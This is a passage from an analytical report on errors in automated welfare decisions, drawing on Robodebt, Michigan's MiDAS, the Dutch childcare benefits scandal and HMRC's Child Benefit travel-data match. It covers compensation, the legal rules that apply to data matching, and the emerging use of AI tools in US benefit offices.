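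There is very little evidence on how often organisations comply with the duty to tell recipients about corrections. The largest recent check is *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), for which the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, gathered answers from 764 organisations, 431 of them public. The questionnaire covered the steps they took to inform recipients, but only about erasure. Failing to tell recipients is not among the seven recurring problems the report identifies. Organisations may do this well, or the need may seldom have arisen, because most had received no erasure requests in the last two years.

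In seventeen cases, regulators raised concerns about organisations whose procedures for handling requests were missing, incomplete or rarely reviewed. Some organisations had trouble finding all the data they held on a person, and one that cannot find its own copies is unlikely to have a good record of who else has them. Regulators who compared private and public organisations found the private ones generally better prepared. The results probably make both sectors look better prepared than they are, because some of the 7,943 organisations contacted did not reply, and some of those may have feared an investigation. Nobody appears to have measured how often a public body that corrects a benefit record tells the agencies that have already used it.

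### Who pays when several parties made the error

Michigan claimants who wanted compensation for false fraud findings had to choose whom to sue: the agency, its consultant CSG, or FAST Enterprises, which built the software.

Grant Bauserman and others sued the agency in 2015. In 2019 the state's highest court limited the claim to people whose money the state had first taken on or after 9 March 2015, because claimants had only six months to act after a seizure. In 2022 it confirmed that claimants could seek damages from the state for a breach of their constitutional rights, and the legislature set aside $20 million that September. A judge gave final approval to the settlement in January 2024, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024).

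The cut-off excluded anyone whose tax refund or wages the state first seized in 2014, even if the accusation was false. Only 8,205 people were eligible, and 3,206 of them filed a claim. The claimants' lawyers said each would receive more than the state had seized. Another 969 awards, averaging $4,131, went to class members who had suffered hardship such as bankruptcy or eviction.

Nakeya Brown drove from Florida to object that she had received nothing from the settlement. The tax authorities had first taken her refund in April 2015, after the cut-off. But another judge had earlier ruled that she was not entitled to unemployment benefits because she had left her hospital job voluntarily, which she denied. The settlement judge sympathised, apologised, and said he had no authority to change the earlier ruling. If that ruling was wrong, she would have had to get a different body to correct it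 before the settlement could help her.

Patti Cahoo and other claimants sued the contractors and individual officials in federal court. After the appeals court ruled two supervisors immune, the four remaining claimants settled with the contractors for $180,000, an average of $45,000 each, InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K* reported. Lawyers for CSG and FAST each said their client would have won at trial, and FAST said the claimants had conceded that it was not responsible for any of the harm.

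FAST's position is stronger than it may sound because the software applied rules the agency had supplied. CSG had recommended averaging, but the agency had not followed its advice to make the accusations clearer. The agency could say it had relied on specialists. Each party could therefore point to a step someone else controlled. The settlement ended the case without a trial, so it did not establish how much responsibility a company shares when it automates an unlawful rule.

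### What people received, and when

Australia has settled the Robodebt class action twice. The first settlement, in 2021, was for A$112 million. About 202,000 class members got nothing from it, and if all the others received a share, the average was less than A$500. The Royal Commission later uncovered evidence that the court did not have in 2021, and the claimants' lawyers reopened the case. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026).

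| Settlement or scheme | Years from the start of the practice to approval | People paid | Total | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, first settlement | 6 (2015 to 2021) | About 231,000 | A$112 million | Under A$500 |
| Australia, second settlement | 11 (2015 to 2026) | About 125,000 | A$475 million | A$3,800 |
| Michigan, Bauserman | 10 (2013 to 2024) | 3,206 | US$20 million | US$4,100 after fees |
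| Netherlands, lump sum | 8 (2012 to 2020) | 44,000 | At least €1.3 billion | At least €30,000 |

These sums are separate from the refunds. SBS News puts the total cost of Robodebt to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The two settlements and their costs account for about A$660 million of that. The remaining A$1.7 billion or so is close to the Senate committee's estimate of the illegitimate debts, so it is probably debts that the government refunded or cancelled. Michigan's agency had promised about $21 million in refunds after its own review in 2017.

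Compensation for an error can lower a person's benefits if an eligibility system counts it as income. Under the 2011-12 rules, a payment of A$3,800 counted as income in one fortnight would have reduced a single person's unemployment benefit for that fortnight to zero. The Australian government therefore planned a law to exempt the Robodebt payments from tax and income tests, and expected people to receive them before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

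The Netherlands paid far more per person. In 2020 the cabinet decided to compensate parents with a lump sum of €30,000, and more for some. It expected several thousand victims, but 44,000 people have received money. The lump sums alone come to at least €1.32 billion. The additional payments make the full cost higher, but there is no reliable total.

### Fast payments or careful ones

In June 2026 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of those 44,000 recipients had not been victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). Most of the dispute concerns one rule. The government counted it as bias if the tax authority had stopped a parent's benefit without first sending a "stop letter", because the parent had had no chance to respond. Parents who said they had received no letter got the benefit of the doubt.

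However, the authority had kept records of its letters. Officials warned from the start that many of these parents had received a letter, but successive ministers in charge of compensation blocked use of the records. Some people involved assumed the records were incomplete. According to NRC's sources, politicians and senior officials also feared seeming to treat the parents unfairly again. In 2026, government auditors found no reason to doubt the records' accuracy.

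The figure of 20,000 comes from seven insiders and internal emails and memos. The ministry did not explicitly deny it, but said nobody could give a well-founded number without reassessing every file. If the figure is right, at most 24,000 recipients were victims, which is close to the earlier estimate that the authority had wrongly treated 26,000 parents as frauds. The two numbers are based on different definitions, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

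At €30,000 each, 20,000 mistaken payments cost at least €600 million. That is about €13,600 for each of the 44,000 recipients, so checking every file would have saved money if it had cost less than that per person. Looking up a letter in an existing archive would surely have cost a small fraction of that. The government spent the money to gain speed and trust, and it isn't clear that it got either. Parents did not have to prove their innocence a second time, but those who really had been wronged now live with the suspicion that half the recipients were not entitled to the money.

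Michigan's settlement paid only people who met a strict cut-off and filed a claim, and 4,999 of the 8,205 eligible people did not file. Some may have decided it wasn't worth the trouble because they had already got their money back. Others may never have seen the notice, since many of the people MiDAS accused had already missed its letters and online messages. Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 35,000 people whose fraud findings the agency reversed received anything from the settlement.

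Choosing how strictly to test claims is like choosing a threshold in record linkage. A stricter test reduces payments to people who were not harmed but excludes more people who were. An agency can reduce both errors by using records it already holds, so that claimants don't have to find them. This approach suits Robodebt well because the department could identify from its own files which debts it had based on averages. In the Dutch case, officials could have used the archive to identify which parents' accounts needed a closer look.

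The archive alone was not enough to decide those cases. It could show that the authority had sent a letter, but not that the parent had received it, and in Australia and Michigan many letters went to old addresses. Sending a letter also did not make it fair to recover the full amount. The government could have immediately paid parents with no letter on file, and asked the others a few questions before paying or refusing them. That would have delayed some payments to real victims, though probably by less time than the Council of State took to act on Rotterdam's letter.

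The right method also depends on the size of the payment. Australia's payments for income apportionment are also flat, at no more than A$600 each, so a mistaken one costs little, and checking every debt could easily cost more than it saved. A mistaken €30,000 payment costs at least fifty times as much, so a short check is worth the delay.

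## When does sharing data reduce errors, and what checks does it need?

An agency can use another body's records to stop or reclaim a benefit, as Centrelink did, or to grant one without asking the claimant for anything. Granting benefits this way has worked better, largely because a missing entry does less harm.

### Renewal without a form

Medicaid is the largest example. Before sending out renewal forms, a state checks the data it can already get, and if they show that someone still qualifies, it renews the coverage without the person having to do anything. By September 2024, states had renewed coverage for more than 56 million people in the mass recheck after the pandemic, according to KFF. They renewed 61% of these people, roughly 34 million, from existing records. The share was at least 90% in a few states but under 20% in Texas and Pennsylvania.

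Suppose a state has to decide whether to renew coverage for 1,000,000 people, of whom 900,000 are still eligible. If it sends everyone a form and 15% of the eligible people do not return it, 135,000 of them lose coverage. Now suppose the state searches its records first, and the records confirm 70% of the eligible people and wrongly confirm 5% of the ineligible ones.

| | Forms for everyone | Records first, then forms |
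|---|---|---|
| Eligible people who get a form | 900,000 | 270,000 |
| Eligible people who lose coverage | 135,000 | 40,500 |
| Ineligible people renewed by mistake | 0 | 5,000 |

The search prevents 94,500 wrong terminations and causes 5,000 wrong renewals, assuming the forms would have caught every ineligible person. If the search misses someone, perhaps because their surname changed, they are only sent a form. In a match designed to stop payments, the same miss could end their benefit. Being sent a form is limited protection, since millions of people lost Medicaid because a renewal was incomplete.

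American schools use a similar match for free meals. Since the 2008-09 school year, states and school districts have had to compare enrolment lists with records from SNAP, the main food assistance programme. A child on both gets free meals without an application. Congress set a target of matching 95% of schoolchildren on SNAP, and by the mid-2010s the Department of Agriculture's reports to Congress put the national rate at about 90%. Parents of unmatched children could still apply on paper.

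The best evidence on how one extra step affects enrolment comes from Massachusetts. The state used to choose a plan for people it had approved for free health insurance who hadn't chosen one themselves. *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?*, by the economists Mark Shepard and Myles Wagner, found that enrolment fell by 33% when the state stopped choosing for them, and that the people who dropped out were disproportionately young, healthy and poor. The policy involved no new data, so the result measures the burden that automatic renewal can remove, not the accuracy of data matching.

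### Pay reported on payday

Robodebt averaged incomes because the tax office held only annual totals. Australian employers now report to the tax office every time they pay their staff, through Single Touch Payroll. According to Services Australia's *Single Touch Payroll for employers*, the agency receives a running total for the year and subtracts the previous total from the latest one to calculate each pay.

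For the warehouse worker in the Robodebt example, the running total would have risen by A$2,000 a fortnight to A$26,000 and then stopped. The agency would have seen 13 fortnights with wages and 13 without, as the worker had truthfully reported, and the A$6,370 debt would not have arisen.

Parliament also changed the benefit rule to suit the data. Since December 2020, Centrelink has counted wages when the employer pays them, not when the person earned them. Staff no longer have to divide a payslip between two benefit fortnights, which caused the income apportionment errors.

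Claimants see the pay figures before the agency uses them. Services Australia fills in the pay on each claimant's regular income report, and it tells employers in *Single Touch Payroll data* that claimants should check the pay and can change it. Claimants first have to confirm that they work for the employer. According to Services Australia, if they reject the same employer twice in their online reports, trained staff investigate. Robodebt also asked people to confirm a figure, but it was an annual total from years earlier, whereas a claimant can now compare last week's pay with a payslip.

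The pay data still has gaps. A partner's pay does not appear automatically, and Services Australia warns its staff that the pre-filled amount may differ from what the employer paid in the reporting period. A missing pay report can also make the subtraction wrong. If the warehouse worker's employer failed to report one pay, the next difference would be A$4,000, and a worker who accepted it without checking would declare two fortnights' wages for a single fortnight.

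Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, uses payroll reports to assess wages month by month. When payday fell on a weekend, some employers paid early, so a claimant could seem to have two months' wages in one month and none in the next. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in the *Johnson* case that the government had acted irrationally in making no allowance for this. The payroll reports were correct, but they covered a different period from the one the benefit used.

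There is no good measurement of how much payday reporting has improved Australian payments. iTnews' *Services Australia prepares to match payroll data to prevent overpayments* reported that the new match was planned to simplify reporting and make compliance checks more accurate. The ANAO, the national auditor, estimated that the agency overpaid A$8.0 billion in 2021-22, or 6.71% of welfare payments. It judged the survey behind such estimates largely robust for measuring total error, but found that the survey could not show how well particular controls worked. The figure also covers pensioners and others with no wages. Comparing error rates among recipients with jobs before and after the change would show its effect. The argument for payday data therefore rests mostly on how it works. That argument is strong because payday data removes the need for the guess that produced most of Robodebt's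 false debts.

### A useful but incomplete travel record

Agencies also have good reason to use data against wrong payments. Britain loses an estimated £55 billion to £81 billion a year to fraud and error, and in March 2026 a committee of MPs called the government's use of data analytics against it "underdeveloped", as Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* (2026) reported. HMRC tried to make better use of data by matching Child Benefit claims with travel records, since it had no reliable way to find claimants who had moved abroad without telling it.

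The National Audit Office traced the scheme to 2021, when HMRC approached the Home Office. By 2023 the two had found a legal basis in the Digital Economy Act, which requires a pilot before any wider use. For the pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office the names, birth dates, addresses and National Insurance numbers of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office identified 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more.

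The records showed intended flights, and the pilot left out ferries and trains. The Home Office warned HMRC that these records alone were not enough to establish where someone lived.

HMRC therefore asked experienced staff to look for wages in its payroll system, Pay As You Earn (PAYE). This required judgement because a pension can look like a wage, and a company director can be on a British payroll while living abroad. The check removed 527 people, 12% of those in the data the Home Office had returned, and other checks removed another 79, including claimants who had died. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 and found 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks.

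HMRC estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments and that the full scheme would return £14 for every £1 spent, when government normally expects at least £3. HMRC also thought the high rate of ineligible claims supported suspending payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. But 1,411 of the 3,656 families were eligible, so even the careful pilot wrongly stopped payments in almost four cases out of ten.

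### Why the payroll check moved

HMRC moved the check because it thought temporary staff could not handle it. It had planned to use people experienced in checking tax credits, but they were not available in time. At a workshop in May 2025, operations, analysis and policy staff agreed to leave the check until the end of an enquiry, after payments had stopped.

The same workshop approved the 14-page letter. The letter's purpose was reasonable, because some people who move to another European country keep their right to Child Benefit under the Brexit Withdrawal Agreement, and the pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information to identify them. But HMRC sent it to everyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area, whatever their nationality, without testing it first or consulting its own customer service specialists.

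The search grew from 12 months of travel to five years without anyone deciding to extend it. HMRC didn't notice until after the rollout had begun, because the Home Office was matching about the same share of claimants as before.

No senior official was responsible for the scheme as a whole, and HMRC made no formal assessment of the risks. A government board had approved the data sharing, but its remit did not cover what HMRC did with the results. HMRC did not tell the board about the changes because it considered them internal matters, but the board said it would have expected to hear of major ones. Similarly, in Robodebt, the agreement with the tax office did not describe what the welfare agency was doing with the data.

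HMRC opened 219 enquiries in the first week and 5,240 in the busiest week of October. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* described some of the people affected. A Belfast mother who flew to Italy and returned through Dublin received a letter saying HMRC had no record of her return. Simon Pilbrow flew from Heathrow to Vienna and back for a five-day holiday in 2023. The pilot scheme's 12-month window would not have covered that trip, and the payroll check would probably have cleared him because he worked for the supermarket chain Tesco.

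A missing return flight cannot explain another case, reported in The Detail's *63% of parents wrongly targeted in HMRC child benefit fraud crackdown*. HMRC stopped paying Tina Pearson, a single parent in east Yorkshire, because she had supposedly moved to Spain, but she had no passport and had never been there. The National Audit Office lists incorrect or misattributed travel records among the problems, so hers may have been a false match, though Pearson feared that someone had stolen her identity.

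### What the change in order did

The auditors compared the two stages using all the matches HMRC had investigated, including those for people the payroll check cleared. The last row gives the total number of eligible claimants in each stage whose payments HMRC had stopped.

| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
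| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%), before payments stopped | 5,327 (22%), after payments stopped |
| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Eligible claimants whose payments HMRC stopped | 1,411 (34%) | 14,156 (59%) |

If HMRC had run the rollout's payroll check before suspending payments, it would have suspended 8,829 eligible claimants instead of 14,156. That is 37% of the matches, close to the pilot's 34%. Moving the check therefore explains nearly all of the rise in the share of matches in which an eligible family lost its payments. The check would still have missed many eligible claimants, because PAYE does not cover self-employed people and people living on benefits have no wages to find.

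Confirmed ineligible cases fell from 54% to 38% of matches. The five-year window probably contributed, because it brought in old trips and even claims for children born after the supposed absence. HMRC attributes the fall to the telephone confirmations it began accepting in late October. Its simplified payroll check was also more generous than the one in the pilot. The order of the checks does not explain the fall, because it does not change who is ineligible.

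If HMRC's explanation accounts for the whole fall, the match was as accurate as in the pilot, but the investigators missed more ineligible claimants. At the pilot's rate, about 12,800 of the 23,794 claimants would have been ineligible, about 3,800 more than HMRC found. If the longer window caused the whole fall, the investigators may have missed no more than in the pilot, but a larger share of the people the match flagged were eligible. HMRC could check by requesting documents from a random sample of the people it cleared by telephone.

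The count of ineligible people is uncertain too. In January 2026, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told MPs that 5,600 cases were still open because the claimants had not responded, and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). By the end of February nearly all the cases had closed, and most of the claimants whom HMRC found ineligible had probably never replied. Not replying is better evidence of ineligibility here than it was in Robodebt, because a family that has emigrated will not see a letter sent to its old address, and one still in Britain should notice when the money stops. Pearson ignored her letter as a likely scam and contacted HMRC only after a payment did not arrive. Still, some of the families who did not reply may have been eligible. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’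 anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reported that about 14% of the cases HMRC had judged ineligible in the pilot were later overturned.

### How many families lost payments wrongly

Published counts range from 3,673 to 17,048. The earliest was low because HMRC had only started to decide cases. The highest was wrong because the first counts included claims that HMRC staff had screened out without opening an enquiry, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of a letter to MPs. Marks (2026) gave corrected monthly figures in a September letter.

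| End of month | Eligible, as first reported | Eligible, as corrected |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,673 | 2,500 |
| November 2025 | 14,994 (63%) | 10,800 |
| December 2025 | 17,048 (71%) | 12,800 |

The corrected count then rose to 13,700 in February and 14,400 by late July 2026 as HMRC finished more cases. The auditors' figure of 14,156 is for April and agrees with HMRC's rounded 14,100 for that month. The auditors counted 9,010 ineligible cases, fewer than HMRC's 9,500, because they treated 507 cases as undecided after HMRC reopened them at the claimant's request. Adding those cases brings the auditors' count to 9,517.

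The National Audit Office also said in its press release that "over 8000" eligible claimants had lost payments without warning. This figure is probably the 8,829 people whom HMRC confirmed as eligible after an enquiry, excluding the 5,327 whom the payroll check cleared. HMRC had stopped payments to both groups, so the combined total is the better measure of the harm. In January, Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026) told parliament in *Child Benefit* that HMRC could not completely separate the two groups, and the auditors did not audit the data behind their later split.

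The best current estimate is about 14,400 families, or 61% of the cases HMRC has closed. In Northern Ireland, HMRC found 744 of 826 flagged claimants eligible, so only about one flag in ten was right, because so many people had come home through Dublin.

### Savings, compensation and a second attempt

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million by ending claims by people who had moved abroad, less than half of the £128 million it had assumed for the year. That is roughly £6,300 for each ineligible claim, similar to the pilot. The auditors urged HMRC to keep trying new methods.

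HMRC backdated payments to the families it cleared. A family with two children receives £44.95 a week at 2026-27 rates, so an eight-week suspension would hold back about £360. HMRC had finished 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, but could not say how long the average family had waited. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each. HMRC points to the low level of complaints and compensation, but people had to show financial loss or distress to be compensated. Fewer than one in 250 of the wrongly suspended families received compensation, but this is a poor measure of how many suffered because few claimed.

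The second rollout began in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week. HMRC now checks the payroll before writing to anyone. Its travel data includes ferries and the Channel Tunnel, and it excludes Northern Ireland claimants who travelled to Ireland. A claimant has a month to reply before payments stop, then another month before HMRC decides. The initial form has six or seven pages, and HMRC asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four.

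By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 of these enquiries and closed about 650, nearly half of them as ineligible. That is better than the first rollout's 39%, but it is an early figure. In December 2025, the first rollout's figure was a misleading 8%, because claimants who proved their eligibility finished first and cases where claimants did not respond closed later. If the same happens again, the final share will be higher.

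Marks expects the savings to fall short of the £350 million originally forecast. To make up some of the difference, HMRC proposes to deliberately search a longer period of travel, as it previously did by mistake. It would exclude absences from before the claim began and avoid investigating the same person twice for the same risk. These safeguards address two known problems with using old records, but they would not help a claimant who can no longer find a boarding pass.

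### The American rule: verify, then give notice

HMRC could suspend payments on an unverified flag because British law left it that discretion. In the United States, for matches covered by the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, an agency may not suspend, cut or end a federal benefit because of a match until it has independently verified the information. Where money is involved, the agency has to confirm the amount, whether the person had access to it for their own use, and the period in which they had it. It must then send the person its findings and allow time to contest them, normally 30 days unless the programme sets its own deadline.

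These requirements address errors that have happened. Massachusetts counted burial savings that people could not spend on themselves, while Robodebt and Michigan's averaging assigned wages to the wrong weeks. An agency can skip verification only for information on identity and on benefits the source agency paid, and only if a board of its own officials has high confidence in the data.

The Act also requires the source agency to stop supplying records if it has reason to believe that the receiving agency is not verifying them and giving notice. Australia's tax office had no such clear instruction when it passed income data to Centrelink.

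HMRC's first rollout would have failed both tests because it stopped payments before verifying anything or hearing from the family. In the second rollout, HMRC gives notice and checks payroll records, which can clear a claimant. But if the payroll check finds nothing and nobody answers the notice, HMRC may still end the claim without separately confirming that the family left.

The Act covers computerised comparisons of records, whatever technology they use, so it applies to simple matching as fully as to complex software. However, it generally covers only matches that involve a federal agency's records, protects only citizens and permanent residents, and exempts certain matches for law enforcement and tax purposes. MiDAS compared claims with wage reports that employers had sent to the same state agency, so the Act would probably not have applied to its accusations. The GAO's 1993 report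 on computer matching found that the Act had done little to improve the quality of agencies' decisions about which matches to run.

### European rules aimed at AI

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, cut, revoke or reclaim them. Developers of such systems will have to manage the quality of the data, test accuracy, keep logs and make sure people can oversee the system. Public bodies will have to assess how a system would affect people's rights before using it, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make the systems they already use comply.

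Few of the systems behind the best-known failures would fall under these duties. The Act covers software that infers from its input how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. It would probably not cover income averaging, MiDAS's fraud rules or HMRC's 12-week threshold, but it would cover the Dutch risk model, which learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications.

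Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and rest solely on automated processing, whether the system uses a fixed rule or a learned model. National law can authorise such decisions if it provides safeguards, and the article does not apply if a member of staff genuinely makes the decision. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had used no automated decision-making for Child Benefit, since staff suspended each payment by hand. However, those staff did not have the payroll evidence that would have stopped more than 5,000 of the suspensions.

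### Australia's unfinished law

Australia has the strongest reason to regulate systems that apply fixed rules, but it still has no general law on automated decisions. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework and a body to monitor and audit automated systems, including their fairness and ease of use. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation held from November 2024 to January 2025. The government has since made the framework one of five AI safety priorities, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

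On 7 September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would carry out both recommendations, The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reported. The bill would require agencies to tell people when automation had determined an outcome, and would let staff override the computer. The government was unlikely to support it because it was still consulting on its own version, according to Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

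A narrower duty begins sooner, on 10 December 2026, when privacy policies must start to include key details about the use of automated decisions, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) explains. That would help someone who reads the policy, but it requires no check before a payment stops. Agencies also haven't always made the disclosures they already promise. An audit described in IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* found that Services Australia had published only 13 of its 32 data-matching protocols and had not fully carried out the Royal Commission's recommendations on data matching.

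Guidance for officials who prepare new laws is more demanding. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from OPC, the office that drafts Australian legislation, advises that a system needs express authority in law to make an administrative decision itself. The risks it lists include "a large volume of inaccurate decisions made in a short period".

The planned framework should cover simple data matching. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* begins from the Royal Commission's call for rules on "automation in government services", which is not limited to AI. A law that excluded systems that use fixed rules would not have covered Robodebt. But a law that applies only when a computer makes the decision could still miss HMRC's manual suspensions and the period of about a year before Robodebt's online system opened, when compliance officers averaged incomes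 by hand.

| Rule, if it had applied to each case | Robodebt's averaging | Dutch risk model | HMRC's first rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 1988 Act: a computerised match of records | Covered | Probably not, since it scored applications | Covered |
| EU AI Act: software that infers its outputs | Probably not covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
| GDPR Article 22: a solely automated decision | Covered in the online system | Probably not, since staff checked the cases | Not covered if staff really decided |
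| Australia's planned framework: automation in government | Covered, if it follows the Royal Commission | Probably covered | Unclear |

Of the four, only the 1988 Act would clearly have applied to both Robodebt and the British match. Whether it applies depends on how the agency obtained its evidence, so an agency cannot avoid it by having a clerk issue the decision. The Act would have done much less about the Dutch model, where the discrimination lay in which applications staff chose to examine. The European duties to test the system and its data are more useful there.

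## What changes when AI agents take over steps of the decision?

Several of the laws just described depend on whether a person or a computer made the decision. Officials at the American benefit offices that have adopted AI say a person still decides. But software now helps choose which cases that person examines, and it reads some of the documents for them.

### What benefit offices use

The most limited tools answer questions about the rules. Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026) describes one, the SNAP Policy Navigator, which the nonprofit Code for America is developing with the AI company Anthropic. A caseworker can ask how a change in a client's income would affect their food assistance, and the tool answers in plain language, cites its sources and suggests next steps. The caseworker still decides whether the household qualifies.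 A wrong answer could mislead every caseworker who asks the same question, but they can check the cited sources.

Other tools read documents or look for mistakes in a case. Michigan's health department uses software to copy figures from pay stubs and a newer AI tool to check SNAP cases before the state pays, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Blake (2026), in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, reports that the newer tool, MiCARA, combines AI with fixed rules. In three months it reviewed 17,500 cases and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than $9 a case. The state has not disclosed how often MiCARA wrongly flags a case, so nobody outside the department can calculate its precision.

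David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March that the tool would target the cases most likely to contain a payment error, then said it could target those "most likely for fraud". Most SNAP payment errors are unintentional, and Michigan's unemployment agency had already treated mistakes as fraud when it used MiDAS. Michigan Public reported in *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) that the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan has since asked for evidence that the new tool works, particularly on complicated applications and those from people whose first language is not English.

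Nevada spent about $1 million on software from the company SAS that gives each potential error a risk score. SAS says the software helped caseworkers find $130,000 a month in overpayments during the first two months, and the state says it has caused no wrongful denials or delays. West Virginia has bought the same product. Garcia's *Florida may hire an AI vendor* reported that Florida's legislature set aside $4 million for an AI contractor. Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia all say that their tools assist caseworkers and do not replace them.

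The systems that already decide cases are mostly older eligibility systems, which make plenty of errors. *'I just wanted to give up'* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes how an error in Michigan's system in 2025 denied Medicaid coverage to Marie Noon, a former bank manager who was eligible for it. It took her months to get the decision reversed. A better system would help people like Noon, so an AI tool should be compared with the software and staff it would replace.

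### Why states want AI before 2027

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a federal law of July 2025, requires states to do more checking and makes some mistakes more expensive. Certain adults on Medicaid will have to show 80 hours a month of work or similar activity, or prove they are exempt. Under the *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026) from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicaid, states must implement this by 1 January 2027. They must also recheck these people's eligibility at least twice a year.

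KFF's *An Early Look at Policy Decisions as States Get Ready* (2026), a survey of state officials, found that six states planned to use AI for the work requirements and 21 had not decided. Five of the six planned to use it to process documents and improve data matching, four to support eligibility staff, and three to deal directly with claimants. Source New Mexico's *New Mexico one of handful of states using AI* reported that the state's AI will check pay stubs, timesheets and class schedules, and help link its eligibility system with its medical claims system, so AI may take part in data linkage there.

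Officials in KFF's focus groups thought data matching could settle 60% to 80% of current cases. Suppose a million people all meet the work requirement and records confirm 70% of them. The other 300,000 get a notice, and 15% do not answer, so one check a year would end coverage for 45,000 people. If the same people got a notice twice a year, about 83,000 would lose coverage by the end of the year. An agent that found the missing evidence for half of the 300,000 would reduce that number to about 42,000. Arkansas's experience makes this the best argument for using an agent. When the state briefly had work rules, most of the people who lost coverage had met them but failed to submit paperwork correctly in time, KFF Health News' *States Rush To Figure Out How To Enforce Trump’s Medicaid Work Requirements* reported.

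The new requirement also brings back the problem that caused Robodebt. It applies by the month, but 25 states plan to check it partly with quarterly wage data. Officials in the focus groups hoped for guidance on averaging income over months. A person can meet the requirement by earning $580 a month, which is 80 times the federal hourly minimum wage. Someone who earned $1,500 in January and nothing in February or March met it in January, but their monthly average of $500 falls short in all three months. An AI agent that divided the quarterly total by three would make the same mistake as Centrelink's software.

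States are under pressure to reduce SNAP payment errors because those with an error rate of 6% or more will generally have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of benefits that the federal government used to fund in full. A state that pays out $2 billion a year could owe up to $300 million. The national error rate was 10.62% in 2025. The rate includes overpayments and underpayments, but officials separately measure how often states wrongly turn away eligible people.

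Suppose a state has 1,000 SNAP households with equal benefits, and 100 of them should receive nothing, so its error rate is 10%. A tool flags 200 households, including 80 of the ineligible ones. If the state refuses all 200, 20 ineligible households remain among 800, and the error rate falls to 2.5%. The state has also refused 120 eligible households, but this error rate doesn't count them, so a state that judged the tool only by that rate would consider it a success.

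States have some time to test AI tools before enforcing the Medicaid work requirement. Landi (2026), in *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*, reports that states may choose a grace period until July 2027, during which they will not deny or end otherwise eligible people's coverage for noncompliance. In that time, they can run an AI tool alongside their staff and compare the results without anyone losing coverage over a wrong answer about compliance.

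### What an agent does that a fixed rule does not

The tools in use so far mostly read, search or flag. An AI agent could also decide which evidence to look for, settle disagreements between records and write up the case. Each of these steps could expose an error or hide it.

A fixed match checks every claimant against the databases its designers chose. If travel records showed that Ruth Kearney, the invented claimant in Belfast, had flown out of the United Kingdom and apparently never come back, an agent could check payroll, find that she was still working for a local firm and clear her before anyone stopped her Child Benefit. HMRC moved this payroll check to the end of its process because it thought temporary staff could not make the judgements the check requires. An agent might make them well, since Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* (2026)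 describes language models as good at extracting specific facts from messy text and flagging uncertain cases. HMRC could test this by giving an agent the pilot's closed cases, without their outcomes, and comparing its answers with those of the experienced staff.

But an agent can also stop searching too early. If it checked the travel data and the address register but skipped payroll, the file would contain two searches and no sign that a third would have cleared Ruth. An auditor can read a fixed rule once and know what it does to everyone, but checking an agent requires a log of every search for every claimant, and the auditor still has to work out which searches are missing.

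An agent could improve most on the old systems by resolving conflicts between records. Ms H, one of the Robodebt complainants, owed nothing, and a note on her file confirmed the date she had left her job. An agent that read the whole file could have found that note. It could also have worked out that "Maccas" and an employer with an unfamiliar formal name were the same business, and counted the wages only once.

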